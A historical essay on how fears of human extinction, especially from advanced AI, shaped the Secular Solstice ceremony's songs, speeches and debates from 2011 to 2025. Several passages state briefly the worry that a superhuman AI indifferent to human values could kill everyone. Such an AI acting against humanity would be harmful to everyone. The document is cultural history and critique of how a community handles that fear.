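# Human Extinction and AI Risk in the Secular Solstice, 2011 to 2026

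## How extinction and AI entered the ceremony, 2011 to 2021

The Secular Solstice is a yearly non-religious winter ceremony of group singing and speeches. Raymond Arnold held the first one in New York in December 2011, with about twenty guests, and people in other cities began holding their own over the next few years. It draws mainly on the rationalist community, which is centered on the website LessWrong and the writings of Eliezer Yudkowsky. Many people in that community work on AI safety, and Yudkowsky's best-known worry is that an AI far more capable than humans and indifferent to them could kill everyone.

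Human extinction has been part of the ceremony from the start, though at first a small part. Early programs included a comic song about it and presented it as one hardship among many. By 2025 Arnold, hosting the large public Solstice in the San Francisco Bay Area, was telling the audience that he did not expect humanity to survive.

### What happens on the night

A full Solstice takes about two hours. Arnold's how-to guide on the Secular Solstice website describes some twenty singalong songs and a few major speeches, in stages of fifteen to twenty-five minutes. The evening opens with cheerful songs that most people know. Then the organizers put out a third of the lights, and the next songs are about death, injustice and the growth of science. They put out another third, and a reading makes the mood much darker. The projector is off by the last song before the low point, so people need to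 be able to sing that song without seeing the words.

A speaker then tells a story by the light of one candle and blows it out, and everyone sits in the dark for a minute, known as the moment of darkness. The lights come back while the audience sings "Brighter Than Today", Arnold's anthem about human progress, which begins with the invention of fire. The remaining songs and speeches are about the modern world and then the future.

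Organizers call this order the arc. It runs from light into darkness and back, and Arnold, Altair and Vaughan (2020) explained to newcomers in *Welcome to Secular Solstice 2020* that it also moves from the past through the present to the future. Arnold regards the arc as the one fixed part of the holiday. In *State of the Solstice 2014* (2014), he wrote that his own songs, and even music, were optional, but that the candlelit story should give people reason to hope "without resorting to comforting falsehoods". That condition is fairly easy to meet when the subject is smallpox, but much harder for a speaker who thinks that everyone in the room will probably die soon of the same cause.

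For the first several years, Arnold wrote a new candlelit speech each winter based on whatever he was grieving. He later decided that a holiday should not depend on an organizer having had a terrible year, and wrote a reusable speech, "The Meditation on Winter", for a small campfire Solstice. The listeners take off their coats. The speaker describes a person who is freezing to death that night and whom nobody present will help, then leads seven slow breaths before blowing out the candle. About seven people die in the time it takes to breathe once. The speech is as bleak as anything in the repertoire, but it is about separate deaths happening now in a world that carries on, and it does not mention extinction.

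### AI on the first night

A few days after the first ceremony, Arnold described it on LessWrong, where he writes as Raemon. He had loved his family's Christmas Eve, with its songs by the fire, but it bothered him that he did not believe the words. He wanted songs of the same weight about things he thought were true.

Arnold wrote that Yudkowsky's essays on human reasoning mattered because anyone who built machine intelligence without first working out what people value could "really, really, wreck the world", and do it more thoroughly than nature ever had. He argued that an artificial general intelligence might improve itself to godlike power with barely any warning. He also argued that the range of possible minds is so wide that one built from scratch would have no particular reason to care about human morality, and that making one that did would be very hard. He complained that everyone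 else was planning for slightly smaller iPhones. He believed that people might one day live as uploaded computer programs, though he was lukewarm about the prospect.

None of this went into the ceremony directly. Arnold instead drew on H. P. Lovecraft, the American horror writer of the 1920s whose stories feature vast alien gods. Lovecraft said his tales rested on the premise that human laws, interests and emotions have no significance in the cosmos at large, which is close to what Arnold feared about an AI. Arnold's family began Christmas Eve with Santa Claus and Frosty the Snowman and gradually moved to "Silent Night", and he thought people needed a similar lead-in before they could be solemn. So he used Lovecraft's Cthulhu and Necronomicon in place of Santa, in songs such as "It's Beginning to Look a Lot Like Fish Men". He said explicitly that these references were a tribute to the ideas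 that made AI and existential risk (the risk of human extinction or of permanently losing humanity's long-term potential) matter, not direct parallels to them. According to a later note on the same post, the Lovecraft theme has since mostly gone.

The fun was meant to draw people in, but Arnold wanted the night to become frightening. In his account, which he called a "Just So Story", early winter festivals took place under a real threat, because a tribe that had not prepared would starve before spring. Modern winter holidays celebrate being safe from that threat. He thought losing the fear was a mistake, because fear of winter had made people study the sky and prepare. His example was Stonehenge, whose builders dragged 25-ton stones for 25 miles and lined them up to mark the solstices.

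The holiday relies heavily on this comparison between winter and extinction, but the comparison has a weakness. Winter returns every year, so people could learn its timing by living through many winters and correcting their mistakes. No one would survive extinction to learn from it. The resolve to prepare therefore carries over from Stonehenge to AI, but much less of the method does.

### The program of 2012

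Arnold spent the following year on a longer and darker version. He tried out songs at a gathering of East Coast rationalists in early 2012. In *Solstice, Then And Now*, Werbos remembers singing "Brighter Than Today" there at eighteen and feeling part of an unstoppable movement toward a better world. That December, fifty people squeezed into a shared house in New York named Winterfell. The surviving running order has 44 items, and Arnold judged it too long.

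A year later, in December 2013, about twenty people in Boston sang a shortened version. *Ritual Report*, an account of that evening, lists the set under headings for each stage of the arc, so readers can see where the pieces about the future came.

| Item | Place in New York, 2012 (of 44) | Stage in Boston, 2013 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "The X Days of X-Risk" | 5th | Twilight |
| Litany on simulated minds | 7th | Twilight |
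| "Mindspace is Deep and Wide" | 8th | Light |
| Litany on unfriendly AI | absent | Twilight |
| "Beyond the Reach of God" | 18th | Into Darkness |
| Moment of darkness | 28th | Darkness |
| "Brighter Than Today" | 30th | Dawn |
| Litany on human values lasting 5,000 years | 41st | Light |
| "Five Thousand Years" | 42nd | Light |

"The X Days of X-Risk" is a counting song modeled on "The Twelve Days of Christmas". Each verse adds a catastrophe and finishes with the end of humanity. In a surviving set of lyrics, nuclear war arrives on the second day and AI on the fifth, in place of the gold rings. "Mindspace is Deep and Wide" takes its title from Arnold's point about the range of possible minds. Both songs came early in the 2012 ceremony, alongside "The Grinch", while the lights were still on. So the most explicit material about AI and extinction was in the comic part of the evening.

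The dark part dealt with death and a universe without a protector. Arnold reported that people cried and held each other during it. After the moment of darkness, the program returned to the future with hopeful songs about becoming a cyborg and staying young forever. "Five Thousand Years", Arnold's song about the far future, came almost at the end, followed only by a brief recap and "The Road to Wisdom". The 2012 program lists it as a reprise of an earlier song about Stonehenge, so the audience heard much the same music when looking back about five thousand years and when looking equally far ahead.

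The Boston group moved "The X Days of X-Risk" from the opening to the twilight stage and replaced a recitation about quantum mechanics with one about unfriendly AI wiping out humanity. These were modest changes by a small group planning hurriedly within a week, but they show how easily the material could move from the joke section toward the serious one.

These songs remained in use. *A Simple Sing Along Solstice* lists the pieces that programs had used most as of January 2025, with 38 appearances for "Brighter Than Today", 17 for "Five Thousand Years" and 15 for "The X Days of X-Risk".

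### The Litany of Tarski, and what is wrong with it

The recitations in the table all follow one formula, the Litany of Tarski. It is named after the logician Alfred Tarski, and its page in the online Solstice archive lists him as the author, with a question mark. The speaker chooses a statement X and recites: if X is true, I desire to believe X; if X is not true, I desire to believe that it is not; let me not become attached to beliefs I may not want. Organizers usually begin with something harmless, such as the sky being blue, and work up to "We are all going to die".

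Applied to human survival, the Litany of Tarski becomes "If humanity will still exist in five thousand years, I desire to believe that it will. If humanity will be gone by then, I desire to believe that it will be gone." The person reciting it is meant to give up both the comfort of assuming humanity will survive and any grim satisfaction in assuming it won't. This works perfectly for the color of the sky, which stays the same whatever anyone believes.

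Survival is different, because what people believe about a danger affects what they do about it. A commenter named PhilipL raised a version of this problem under the Boston report, asking whether it bothered anyone else to apply the Litany to statements that did not yet have a truth value. Some replies defended the practice by arguing that the future is already as real as the past. Arnold, who organized the big New York Solstice, replied that he regretted his 2012 choices. He had left the Litany out of the 2013 New York ceremony, and if he used it again, he would apply it only to matters where people's beliefs could not affect the truth.

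Another commenter gave the extreme case, a claim that is true if, and only if, you give it less than a 10% probability. If you give it 5%, the claim is true, and since you can work that out, you should be nearly certain of it. But once you are nearly certain, the claim is false, so you should drop to nearly zero, which makes it true again, and no probability is stable. The commenter added that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley organization that works on the risks of advanced AI, had found a way to make sense of such claims. In this approach, you give the claim a probability of 10% but are sure only that your own number is "approximately 10%". Because you cannot tell exactly which side of 10% you are on, you cannot deduce whether the claim is true, and the cycle stops.

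In the extinction version, suppose unfriendly AI will wipe out humanity if and only if people think this unlikely and therefore do nothing. The Litany calls for believing the truth, but an audience that thinks extinction unlikely will let it happen, and one that thinks it likely will prevent it, so either belief becomes false because the audience holds it.

How much this matters in practice is less clear. The same commenter argued that raising awareness only slightly reduces existential risk, so it could be rational to expect disaster whether or not one personally tries to stop it, and said that the Solstice had made them feel this. The commenter also wondered whether the probability of disaster even if everyone did their best was too demoralizing to consider at a Solstice. Arnold replied that the Solstice was meant to be scary, and that one of its main points was that the world may end and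 the outcome may depend on us. He granted that one person's effect on the odds might be small, but he had found the circularity distracting, and he thought that everyone who attends Solstices might together have an influence they should take responsibility for.

The narrower statement "If humanity will die out unless people act, I desire to believe that" would avoid most of the trouble. It also leaves out the question that frightens people most, whether acting will be enough.

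### "Beyond the Reach of God" and the wider public

The main reading in the dark section is most often an essay by Yudkowsky. Its stage version, *Beyond the Reach of God (Spoken Word Version)*, starts from a child's idea of a God who will not make you a sandwich but will surely step in once things become horrible enough. Yudkowsky then asks what would happen mathematically in a universe with given starting conditions and rules. In his account, not even God can change the answer, and the calculation does not stop when the results become too horrible.

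The essay was originally part of an argument about AI, as Arnold explains in his introduction to the spoken version. He says he cut it down to the parts that apply most universally, and that he wanted it to help atheists understand the kind of world they live in. The spoken version leaves out AI but keeps the premise that makes extinction possible. A commenter on Arnold's 2014 report took the message to be that nothing will protect humanity from an existential risk, so people must take responsibility for preventing one. A longtime attendee and organizer quoted in *General Thoughts on Secular Solstice* puts the message as "Humanity does not have plot armor" and considers the essay the emotional core of the moment of darkness.

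Arnold made the cuts for an audience he hoped to attract. In 2014 he ran the New York Solstice with two secular congregations, Sunday Assembly and Ethical Culture, as co-sponsors, and about half of its 180 attendees came from outside the rationalist and effective altruist communities. Effective altruists try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers, and the two groups overlap heavily. San Diego's Solstice that year, with around a hundred adults and twenty children, had no connection to LessWrong. In *State of the Solstice 2014* Arnold called the Bay Area's event the most explicitly transhumanist of the year. Transhumanists hope to use technology to overcome human limits such as aging and death. *The Bay Area Solstice*, the event's invitation, said guests would confront death and also celebrate humanity's power to abolish it.

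The feedback surprised Arnold. Newcomers who had never heard of transhumanism barely noticed even fairly direct messages against death. People who knew the ideas and disliked them were uncomfortable, as were people who worried about what their friends would think. One attendee objected to the suggestion that people should live forever. Arnold concluded that an event could work on several levels at once, though it had taken him a couple of years of practice to do this. Extinction still remained part of the ceremony, and the content notes for New York in 2015 included a promise of "unflinching discussion" of it.

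Arnold also had doubts about building a ritual around one specific fear. He raised them in his report on Petrov Day, a separate small-group ritual that Jim Babcock created about the nuclear war that nearly began on September 26, 1983. Its candles include one for friendly AI and one for unfriendly AI, and participants hold a flame close to them and choose not to light them. Arnold liked the ritual, but he worried that particular ideas can turn out to be false or less relevant than they seemed. He suggested that groups rotate such rituals from year to year to avoid getting too attached to one theme, such as AI.

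### Soares's dawn

About 130 people attended the 2014 Bay Solstice, held on December 13 in a hall in Oakland. Oliver Habryka closed it with a speech written by Nate Soares, who was running MIRI by the end of the decade. Soares published the speech the next day as *This is a Dawn* (2014).

It begins, with all the candles lit again, by claiming that humanity has conquered winter. Smallpox is gone, and Soares's younger sister, who had a tumor on her brain stem, was alive at almost twenty-three because surgeons could install a shunt. But, it continues, more than a hundred million people have no shelter, a million people will die within the week, and a billion more will die before anyone can conquer death.

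Soares mentions extinction as one of several concerns, writing that some people in the room have glimpsed the full extent of suffering in the world, some have seen challenges that threaten the species, some want to protect a child, and some have taken on death itself. The published text never mentions AI, but Soares names two fears about the future: that the "powerful machine" made of seven billion people will kill itself, and that humanity will reach the stars but leave behind whatever was valuable. The second is close to a standard worry about AI, that it might carry civilization forward without human values, though Soares doesn't specify a cause.

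Soares says he does not know whether humanity will succeed or fail, and compares it to a machine heading for a cliff. He finds hope in the machine being made of people, including some in the room, who can change its course. He describes the present as a dawn and says that if people can get a little further, others will see the day. After the speech, everyone sang "Five Thousand Years". The speech meets Arnold's condition about comforting falsehoods because Soares could honestly leave the odds unstated.

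### Other disasters, 2015 to 2020

No single threat dominated the ceremony for the rest of the decade. In *Reflections* (2015), his speech for the next Bay Solstice, Soares argued against people who think civilization is not worth defending. Arnold's speech after he moved to Berkeley, *Eternal Winter, Endless Light*, was about North Korean warheads and missiles that could reach the West Coast. He told the audience that to pass on knowledge you need mentors and children, and "you need there to be a future".

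The Bay organizers of 2018 built their program around disasters short of extinction and the rebuilding that follows. They asked one speaker to change the second-to-last sentence of a speech to fit the theme. The speaker disagreed, and the published version, *Speech Worlds That Never Were*, restores the original sentence on the ground that Solstice is about "complete and irrecoverable disaster". According to *Boston Solstice 2019 Retrospective* (2019), Boston's 2019 program had two themes: existential risk and coordination across boundaries.

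The Bay Solstice of December 15, 2019, filled a planetarium in the Oakland hills. Its creative director, mingyuan, wanted it to be about the brokenness of the world and taking responsibility because nobody else will, while admitting that "we still might fail" even if everyone does their utmost (*Bay Solstice 2019 Retrospective*, 2020). Of the 28 pieces, "The X Days of X-Risk" came second, still in its comic slot. "There Will Come Soft Rain", presumably a setting of Sara Teasdale's poem about nature carrying on without humankind, came eighth and was among the least liked. "Singularity", a boisterous song about a technological future, came near the end with a warning that the future it described was "oddly specific and probably false". Thirty-one of the 43 people who rated it loved it. Only "Eulogy", a personal speech by Habryka just before the moment of darkness, was loved by more raters.

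For the moment of darkness, which was two minutes of silence, mingyuan asked people to look up at the stars and think of someone they had lost. Many told her afterwards that this had not moved them because they had never lost anyone close to them. Focusing on a danger to everyone in the room would have avoided this problem.

The complaints about distress followed the same pattern. Some attendees were very upset at being reminded that they were lonely or could be achieving more. In mingyuan's view, the Solstice should not change in response, because its whole point was to remind people that the universe is vast, dark and cold. A commenter called this irresponsible, guessed that about a tenth of attendees came away worse off, and wanted the second half of the ritual to do more to bring people back together. Another replied that a gentler Solstice would have a different audience without including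 more people, but agreed that the community should get better at looking after people afterwards. Nobody in this exchange argued about the odds of human survival. When Arnold returned to host in 2025, he wanted a "darker darkness" than any large public Solstice had tried, as he wrote in *Follow Through on Bay Solstice* (2025).

The pandemic moved the 2020 ceremony online. According to *Secular Solstice 2020* (2020), about 225 people took part, using software that a group of friends had built to let people in different homes sing together. The opening speaker told them that they could leave if they were in no state to dwell on how awful reality can get, and that the afterparty would have a corner for people who wanted help processing it.

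The running order in Secular Solstice's *North America 2020* (2020) has no "X Days of X-Risk" and no title that names AI. The ceremony opened with "Necronomicon", kept from the Lovecraft years, and the candlelit part began with a speech titled "Grief Comes in Many Forms". An essay about the eradication of smallpox, "500 Million, But Not a Single One More", followed the minute of silence. People heard it just as the first COVID vaccines were going out. Arnold and Soares contributed a meditation on the future, and the last song was "Five Thousand Years".

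## Bay Area programs as pessimism about AI grew, 2022 to 2024

On April 1, 2022, Yudkowsky announced on LessWrong that MIRI had a new strategy, "Death with Dignity". He wrote that humanity would not work out how to make a superhuman AI safe, and that people should now try to help it die with slightly more dignity. The date let readers dismiss the post as an April Fools' joke, and near the end an imaginary reader asks whether it is one. Many people who replied took the pessimism as sincere.

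Yudkowsky measured dignity in bits, as the logarithm of humanity's odds of survival. Doubling a tiny chance of survival adds about one bit, so raising it from 1% to 2% adds about as much dignity as raising it from 0.001% to 0.002%. By this measure, people who are almost sure that everyone will die can still do work that counts, without having to persuade themselves that it will succeed.

The commenter AI_WAIFU answered that, whatever the odds, this was "tantamount to giving up", and that nobody would fight as hard for dignity as for a future they actually wanted. Another proposed keeping Yudkowsky's estimate but replacing the word "dignity" with "heroism". Others were relieved to stop pretending that things would probably work out. A coworker of Yudkowsky's thought that different attitudes would suit different people, and added that most people working full-time on AI alignment gave a far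 lower probability that AI will cause human extinction or something comparable, known as p(doom).

More bad news came that spring, within a week of the essay. Google described PaLM, a language model that could explain jokes, and OpenAI showed DALL-E 2, which made pictures from written descriptions. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November, less than three weeks before that year's Bay Solstice.

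Arnold later dated his own worry about the holiday to 2022. He wrote in 2025 that he had tried from the beginning to make Solstice a healthy way of looking at extinction in near mode, as something concrete and close. Once his p(doom) "crept over 50%", he began to feel that Solstice was no longer helping in the way he wanted. The arc had always ended with hope for the far future, which is harder to sing about if you think humanity probably won't reach it.

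### December 2022

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and one of the community's best-known bloggers, led the Bay Solstice on December 17, 2022, at the Chabot Space and Science Center in Oakland. *Bay Solstice 2022 Call For Volunteers* (2022) gives his address for anyone who wanted to give a speech or sing, and lists mingyuan, who had directed the 2019 ceremony, on the team.

It is hard to tell whether the evening was darker than earlier ones, because a full running order for 2022 does not seem to be available. *A Simple Sing Along Solstice* mentions significant gaps in the Bay programs that organizers have posted. The audience sang "Brighter Than Today" as usual, and *Brighter Than Today Versions* (2023) includes a recording.

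Secular Solstice's *Introduction (Bay 2022)* (2022) records the opening speech. The speaker said that for 5,012 years (five thousand since Stonehenge and twelve since Arnold's first Solstice) the world had been "faking us out with sham apocalypses", because every winter the plants die and the days shrink, and then the sun comes back. The speaker said the fakes had recently become more intense, with a spike in the pandemic and a war involving a nuclear power. "The less said about this autumn, the better", the speaker added, probably meaning the collapse of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been a major donor to effective altruism.

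The speaker recalled that Arnold had asked at the first Solstice whether the world would last another five thousand years, and said that "now some of us wonder if it will make it another twelve". The speaker took the number twelve from the age of the holiday, so it was hardly a forecast, but it was a much shorter horizon than the one in "Five Thousand Years". The speech never mentions AI, and it closes with a variation on an old joke about Jewish holidays: the world tried to kill us, it failed, let's sing.

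The evening also included a piece by Claude, Anthropic's AI model, which had not yet been released to the public. Arnold mentioned it in 2025, when he called a newer attempt by Claude not very good but dramatically better than the 2022 piece. He did not say whether the 2022 piece was a song or a speech, or what it was about.

None of this is good evidence that the Bay program changed in 2022. Arnold began to worry that year, but he was describing his own state of mind. He later called the 2023 ceremony the darkest big Bay Solstice since 2019, so he presumably did not find 2022 darker.

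The evidence of a change is better in Washington, DC. Werbos (2022), in *Solstice in 2022 (DC)*, told the audience that there had been "a lot of talk" that year among rationalists and effective altruists about near-term human extinction, so she had chosen the theme of hard situations where people cannot tell whether to hold on or let go. She kept the theme broad so that it would also work for people who were not worried about extinction.

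### The program of 2023

Anna Tchetchetkine led the next Bay Solstice, on December 16, 2023, at the Freight & Salvage, a music venue in downtown Berkeley. She had attended since 2015 and helped direct the choir. Two years later she told Royster, for *At Bay Area’s Secular Solstice, Rationalists Grapple with AI Doomsday*, that she was "not as doomy as Ray", meaning Arnold, but found AI doom plausible, "which is scary".

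*My Detailed Notes & Commentary from Secular Solstice* (2024), by Jeffrey Heninger, is the fullest account of the evening. Heninger was a Christian who lived in a rationalist group house and worked in an AI safety office. About five people had told him they wanted to know what he would think of the event. He took notes throughout, even in the dark, and published them with his objections. His list of the program follows.

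| Stage | Songs and speeches, in order |
| --- | --- |
| Bonfire | "The Circle"; "Life Is Too Short to Fold Underwear"; "Time Wrote the Rocks"; "Underrated Reasons to Be Thankful"; "Bold Orion" |
| Embers | "The Fallen Star"; "On Wanting Things" |
| Night | "Bitter Wind Lullaby"; "Hymn to Breaking Strain"; "For Every Ailment Under the Sun"; "No One Survives"; "Songs Stay Sung"; "Call and Response: Defiance" |
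| Dawn | "Brighter Than Today"; "Half Monkey, Half God"; "Song of the Artesian Water"; "I Have Seen the Tops of Clouds" |
| Morning | "We Will Not Die of This"; "Ballad of Smallpox Gone" |
| Tomorrows | "Level Up"; "The Orange"; "The Great Transhumanist Future"; "Five Thousand Years"; "What a Wonderful World" |

"The X Days of X-Risk", the comic song that came second in 2019, was missing from the program. AI first came up in "The Circle", in a friendlier role. The song is about people extending their moral concern from kin to neighbors, then to all humanity, and eventually to "feathers, fur, and silicon".

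The mood began to darken in Embers. In "The Fallen Star", a dying star offers to grant a wish, and the narrator lists so many that the star goes out before he finishes. The next speaker said that it is hard to want things when you do not feel safe, and that people often deal with what is broken by denying it. The speaker called this the night to notice what was broken, including existential risk. The organizers then said that anyone who was too uncomfortable could step outside. Heninger doubted that many people would have the courage to walk out.

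A therapist who worked at MIRI gave the main speech of the Night, "For Every Ailment Under the Sun". The title comes from a Mother Goose rhyme that advises looking for a remedy if there is one and not minding if there is none. According to Heninger's notes, she talked almost entirely about AI and mentioned other disasters as an afterthought. She said that the end of humanity would be the end of all good things, that she was in love with living and preferred not to stop, and that AI might kill the children of people in the room. For most people, she said, this danger was among the things they could not control. She added that people were bad at acceptance and that grieving properly took active work.

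Then she paused for a breath and pointed out that she and her children still existed. She said that it was too soon to give up and that human brains thrive on trying. She suggested that people improve their own corner of the world, notice that the present was often fine, and leave plenty of room for play. She also gave them permission to work on something other than AI. She admitted that she had not worked out how to live with the threat herself, and that she doubted whether the usual strategies would help.

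The rhyme fits AI risk less well than it fits an illness with a known prognosis, because nobody knows whether a remedy exists, and an individual who cannot do much about AI might belong to a group that can. The therapist's advice covered both possibilities, which may be why Heninger heard it as a grab bag. He thought much of the advice was good, but the speech as a whole was probably depressing.

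His entire comment on the next song, "No One Survives", was "Seems bad."

The program turned back toward the light with "Songs Stay Sung", by Mulford and Windborne, in a version whose words the Solstice team edited. The last verse imagines worlds dying and stars burning out, followed by the line "When the last light fades, our lives stay lived". The comfort is that nothing can undo what has already happened. This reminded Heninger of the philosopher Spinoza, for whom, as Heninger put it, past and future are equally real, like the frames in a reel of film.

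The consolation in "Songs Stay Sung" differs from the one in Soares's 2014 speech, which relied on people still having a chance to change course. The song would be just as true if humanity died out the following year, but it gives nobody a reason to try to prevent that. The next piece, a call and response called "Defiance" about making light in an indifferent universe, made up for this. Heninger considered it the thesis of the program.

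Dawn began with "Brighter Than Today", followed by another speech by Soares, "Half Monkey, Half God", which moved from civilization to the individual mind. Soares described each person as partly a monkey who was not built for decisions of this size, and said that people should check in on the monkey and stand by it even after failing. Before "I Have Seen the Tops of Clouds", a speaker said that it was not good to be hopeless, but that people should not depend on hope to be OK, because hope is uncertain.

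The first speech of Morning, given by a pregnant woman, was about childbirth. Deaths of mothers have fallen from about 1% of births to about one in 3,000, and deaths before adulthood have fallen from half of all children to about 4%. The speech's title, "We Will Not Die of This", nearly repeated the 2022 speaker's words about surviving the winter. A song about the end of smallpox followed.

The last stage, Tomorrows, moved abruptly from a short poem about the pleasure of buying an orange to "The Great Transhumanist Future", set to the tune of "Big Rock Candy Mountain". In the song, a coder takes the sun apart "in another twenty years with some big old computer", and people upload their minds and make branching copies of themselves. Next came "Five Thousand Years", a song about immortality and space colonization. Then everyone stood, linked arms and sang "What a Wonderful World".

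Tchetchetkine had changed one word of that last song, so the audience sang that today's babies "may", rather than "will", learn much more than the singer will ever know. She got a lot of feedback about it. She had considered the same change for "The Great Transhumanist Future", but its author, who writes as Alicorn, preferred to keep "will".

### Heninger's objections and Tchetchetkine's reply

In *General Thoughts on Secular Solstice*, his companion essay of March 2024, Heninger wrote that speakers had talked about existential risk from AI more than any other problem. He objected less to the amount than to speakers treating it as common knowledge that AI was likely to kill everyone, without arguing for it. Since people often believe whatever is normal around them, he thought that respected members of the community were spreading the belief this way. He compared this to a "Dark Art of Persuasion".

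He suspected that the organizers and speakers were much more pessimistic than the audience. He put the median p(doom) in the room at 25%, with a question mark, compared with about 5% for AI researchers and 0.5% for forecasters. He stated the last two figures as fact, but the first was one attendee's guess in early 2024. If he was right about the room, most people there were frightened with good reason, since a 25% chance of everyone dying is enormous, but they did not think it was likely.

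He said the most pessimistic statement of the night came from a speaker who implied that there was a proof that alignment would fail. The speaker hoped the proof had a subtle flaw, like the one in Lord Kelvin's argument that powered flight was impossible.

Tchetchetkine replied that this came from the lyrics of "I Have Seen the Tops of Clouds". Dan Speyer had written the lines. She did not know whether he believed such a proof existed, but she certainly did not. She had written new music for the song because she thought its message was important, and the line was close enough to what she did believe.

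Most of her reply was about how much agreement a program implies. She had chosen every piece, but she fully endorsed only those she had written herself, and perhaps not even those. Speakers had accepted some of her suggestions and rejected others. Songs were hard to change because they have to rhyme and people who know them by heart dislike changes. The work was also spread across many people. Her logistics lead estimated that volunteers had given at least a thousand hours, including 29 hours of practice and rehearsal by each of the 22 choir members.

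Tchetchetkine (2023) had made the same point at the start, in *Introduction (Bay 2023)*, telling the audience that they might disagree with some of what they heard and that "This is not a liturgy, it's a reflection from one particular set of perspectives". Heninger thought the therapist was unwise to give advice on a problem she had not solved, but Tchetchetkine did not think anyone had solved grief and fear.

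Heninger partly agreed, saying that "Songs Stay Sung" seemed less strange to him as one response to the darkness than as the official one. But he maintained that including a belief in Solstice marks it as acceptable for high-status people to hold, whether or not the organizers tell anyone to adopt it.

I think counting disclaimers is the wrong way to settle this, because Heninger and Tchetchetkine were partly talking about different things. Tchetchetkine showed that nobody was prescribing a doctrine. That doesn't answer Heninger's complaint about common knowledge, since a patchwork of perspectives can still leave one out, and his notes do not include any speaker who thought the danger from AI was small. A longtime organizer of Boston Solstices also replied to Heninger, saying that Solstice has always presupposed its worldview without arguing for it. That is true of the absence of God, on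 which most of the audience agreed. It is a weaker defense of presupposing how probable the danger from AI is, because Heninger's guess was that the people on stage and the audience differed on that.

Heninger also found it jarring to hear so much about AI killing everyone and then sing about a paradise that only powerful AI could build. He pointed out that such hopes had motivated some of the people now building it, and quoted a tweet in which Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, credited Yudkowsky with doing more than anyone to accelerate artificial general intelligence. He wrote that "if you find yourself believing that your hopes are killing you", perhaps you should have different hopes. He read the lyric about the coder who dismantles the sun within twenty years as a call to speed up AI, and thought people let claims pass in songs that they would dispute in a speech.

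Tchetchetkine strongly disagreed with that reading. The song has a fictional narrator, and she was fairly sure that neither she nor Alicorn wanted to speed up AI development. She had introduced the song as one possible bright future because she found a detailed vision more motivating than a bland one that everyone could accept. She added that, as creative lead, she took no position on tearing apart the sun.

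Her answer addresses the charge of recklessness, but the tension Heninger noticed was real. In 2012 the songs about cyborgs and endless youth also followed the dark part of the evening, but that part was about death in general. In 2023 the audience heard that AI might kill their children and, an hour or so later, sang about how it might benefit them. The two beliefs are consistent, since the same technology could do either, but the program left people to make that connection.

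### The 2024 program, and who felt left out

Ozy Brennan led the 2024 Bay Solstice. *Bay Area Winter Solstice*, on Ronnie's Awesome List, lists it for Friday, December 20, again at the Freight & Salvage, and invites people "to celebrate humanity and reflect on our place in the universe". *Bay 2022 Solstice* (2022) has the same sentence, so the public invitation had not become gloomier.

Arnold described Brennan's program a year later as about the daily lives of people who do not necessarily feel that they can be among the main shapers of the future. He counted himself among those who do want to make a dent in the universe, and thought Brennan had still acknowledged the things he cared about. So the Bay ceremony did not grow darker every year, since the program before Brennan's had been about whether humanity would survive.

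Some people who were worried about existential risk and hoped to do something heroic about it told Arnold they were sad that the 2024 Solstice had not been for them. Some of them had felt the same about 2023, which puzzled him because Tchetchetkine's program that year was explicitly about whether humanity would survive. Others complained that her program had not been dark enough. Arnold disagreed, and guessed that they had missed the darkness because it was not the kind they expected.

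These verdicts all come from Arnold's recollection of what people told him, so they don't show how many people felt each way. But they fit what Heninger recorded: the therapist moved from grief to advice within a single speech, and the songs after the Night assumed there would be a future. Someone who expected to die of AI could have found that too quick, while Heninger, who did not expect to, found the same speech depressing.

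Programs in other cities developed differently. Washington's theme for 2023 was "Failed Experiments", according to Secular Solstice's *Why Solstice Why Failed Experiments* (2023). In a later speech, Werbos said that for many people the world had looked more likely to end soon every year since ChatGPT came out, and that her programs now had more pieces about making meaning in limited time. She added that she would never want Solstice to glorify extinction. It is unclear whether New York moved in the same direction. Boston kept singing the 2013 version of "Brighter Than Today". *Boston Secular Solstice 2024* (2024), the announcement for that December's event, says both that nobody can tell what the future will be and that "Tomorrow will be brighter than today."

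## The 2025 Bay Solstice and the possibility of a last one

Arnold had mostly left the Bay Solstice to other people for years, but he returned to host the one on December 6, 2025, because AI was advancing so quickly. *Future Proofing Solstice* (2025), which he posted a few days earlier, describes two ways of treating the question of whether humanity will survive.

Arnold saw two honest options. He could tell the audience that he did not know how 500 people could look at that question together in a healthy way if the answer was no, and that the ceremony would therefore not look at it closely. Or he could work out how to do it well. He wanted to avoid a ceremony that raised the question but worked only if the answer was yes. If people are going to finish by singing about the far future whatever they think of the odds, you can't tell from their singing whether they expect to get there.

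He took the second course. He had been thinking about the problem for three years, and wrote that he would have done something else if he had not thought he had a decent chance of succeeding. Another reason, given in *Follow Through on Bay Solstice*, was that he expected many people in the community to be carrying grief they had not dealt with. He thought a ceremony like this needed to happen once, but that repeating it every year would be a bad mistake.

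To look at extinction in near mode, people had to imagine it happening to them within a few years. People can do this without thinking it likely, just as a healthy thirty-year-old can write a will. Arnold said he was not trying to change anyone's estimate. He guessed that fewer than a quarter of those attending were as pessimistic as he was, and that many others did not know how to think about the question. He wanted to let people grieve in advance, much as the Stoics practiced imagining their losses, so that a vague fear would affect them less.

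It is hard to do this without influencing what people believe. When the founder of a holiday tells people in a dark room that he expects humanity to die out, anyone who respects his judgment has some reason to become more worried. Arnold knew this and warned organizers against using a ritual with a "somewhat-hypnotic arc" to shape beliefs. He tried to address the problem by presenting the pessimism as his own view. That partly answers Heninger's complaint about 2023, when speakers treated the danger as common knowledge, but it does not remove his influence on the audience's beliefs.

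Some readers doubted that a healthy way existed. One compared believing that the world will end to being in a car crash, which hurts your body however well you handle it. Another replied that people in encircled armies and besieged cities had faced something similar, and that there were better and worse ways to bear it. A third suggested learning from the staff of the seed bank in besieged Leningrad, who thought in terms of honor and future generations, but noted that this had inspired people with a heroic job to do. Another problem with the example is that human extinction would leave no future generations to save the seeds for.

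### The evening of December 6

The ceremony filled the 490-seat theater at the Freight and featured a live band and a choir of 28. According to Royster, the guest list included researchers from Google DeepMind, Anthropic, MIRI and Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, so some of the audience were building the technology the evening was about. Organizers handed out strings of battery-powered fairy lights in the lobby.

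The organizers also streamed the event publicly, as they had announced in *Livestream for Bay Secular Solstice* (2025), and a recording of about three hours exists. Royster's article is the main written source for the order of the program, and the staging details come only from it.

The first song was "Always Look on the Bright Side of Life", which Monty Python wrote for a crucifixion scene. The next was "Bring the Light", one of the holiday's own songs. Arnold had put extra work into making the music easy to sing along to. He arranged the songs so that they gradually became harder and people learned the skills they would need later without feeling that they were in a lesson.

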